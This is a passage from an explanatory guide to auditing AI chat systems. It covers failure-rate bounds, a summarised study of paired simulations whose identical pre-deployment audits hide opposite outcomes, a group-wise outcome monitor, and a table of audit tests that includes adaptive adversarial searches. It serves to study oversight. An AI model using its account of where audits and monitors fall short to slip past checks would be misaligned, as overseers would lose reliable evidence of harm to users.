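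The 3,000 conversations must also be independent. If they come from 30 accounts, and failures depend on what each account has stored, they may provide only 30 independent observations, which raises the upper bound to 9.5%. Even if all 3,000 are independent, a grader that misses half of all failures, whatever their type, doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

A clean result on a covering design shows only that each pair of message kinds appeared without causing a failure in the auditor's runs. The formula can't be used to estimate a failure rate for users from this result, because the design's 2,809 histories aren't a random sample of ordinary use.

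### Identical audits with opposite outcomes

Sometimes a larger audit of the same kind can't help. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) built simulations in which an agent proposes an update, such as a new rule about who may use a sensitive part of a system. Each simulation has two versions with identical records before deployment. The update remains safe after deployment in one version, but in the other it later harms a group of users, for example because more of them start to use the sensitive part.

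They created 272 such pairs and ran each for 50 rounds of updates. All 13,600 audit inputs matched exactly between the two versions. Nine decision rules, ranging from simple thresholds to more elaborate statistical tests, therefore made the same decisions in both.

By the equal-distribution argument, any such rule has the same probabilities in both versions of approving the update (p), blocking it (q) and declining to decide (r). Its error rate is p in the harmful version, where approval is wrong, and q in the safe version, where blocking is wrong. Since p + q = 1 − r, at least one of these error rates is (1 − r)/2 or more. The rule can therefore avoid errors in both versions only if it never decides. If it declines to decide 20% of the time, it is wrong at least 40% of the time in at least one version.

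New evidence can help determine whether an update is safe when the existing evidence cannot. Behera and Payal added a monitor that records whether each new use of the update causes harm and which group it affects. The monitor approves the update if the harm rate is reliably at or below 15% in every group, blocks it if the rate is reliably above 15% in any group, and otherwise waits. With 20,000 attempted observations, it made the correct decision in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs for each of the 272 safe and 272 harmful cases.

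No harmful case passed in the final results, but Behera and Payal warn that this "is not zero risk". Even if the 272 harmful cases were a random sample of real ones, the upper bound on the error rate would still be 1.1%. The cases are artificial, so they don't measure how often cases with identical audits have different outcomes in practice.

Behera and Payal tested the monitor under 18 combinations of group size, missing data and distance from the 15% threshold. It became reliable within 20,000 observations in only four. A group making up 2% of users supplies only about 400 of those observations, or 200 if half the outcomes are missing. The monitor assumes that outcomes are independent, that harm rates stay constant and that missing outcomes are no more harmful than recorded ones. Because it relies on real outcomes, some users may suffer harm before it reaches a decision, so a small trial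 is safer than a full release.

### Choosing a test

The table gives the least demanding test that can answer each question. The resource requirements are examples from this and earlier sections, and weaker effects require more data.

| Question | Weakest sufficient test | Main assumptions | Example of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the system fail on a first message? | Fresh sessions | The messages represent how users begin, and no stored memory affects the replies | 3,000 replies without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% |
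| How often does it fail in ordinary use? | A random sample of logged conversations, graded with their history | Usage stays the same, and the grader recognises failures | 3,000 independent conversations without a failure give an upper bound of 0.1% |
| Does one reply help to predict the next? | Pairs of adjacent replies | The auditor fixes the messages or randomises their order | 30 pairs, if the system repeats itself 80% of the time |
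| Does the order of two questions matter? | A question-order test | The auditor assigns the order at random | 600 conversations in each order for an effect of 8 points |
| Do replies depend on more than the preceding turn? | A memory-order test on whole conversations | Conversations don't differ in topic or type of user | 80 three-turn sessions for a strong pattern; far more for longer memory |
| Did a particular part of the history change the reply? | A replay test that changes only that part | The auditor controls the rest of the history | 200 replies after each history to separate failure rates of 10% and 20% |
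| How does the system react to something users never do? | A scripted off-path history | The auditor knows which event to create | Five games to separate tit-for-tat from grim trigger |
| Does stored memory affect later chats? | The same message in accounts with different pasts | The accounts start out alike and don't share memory | Many accounts, because chats in one account aren't independent |
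| Can the auditor treat certain histories as equivalent? | Comparisons between those histories, with the same later messages | The chosen tolerance is small enough, and the later messages are the ones that matter | 64 runs per condition when behaviour is very consistent |
| Can a determined user cause a particular failure? | An adaptive search; only success settles the question | An automatic grader can recognise the failure | A few thousand queries for each model and type of failure |
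| Does the system follow its specification in every conversation? | A complete test suite | A limit on hidden states, a reliable reset and no randomness | About 5,000 conversations for a two-state bot with 50 kinds of message and one possible extra state |
| Will an update remain safe when the records before deployment can't settle it? | Monitoring of new outcomes in each group | Outcomes are independent, rates are stable and missing data are unrelated to harm | 20,000 observations in favourable cases; more for small groups |
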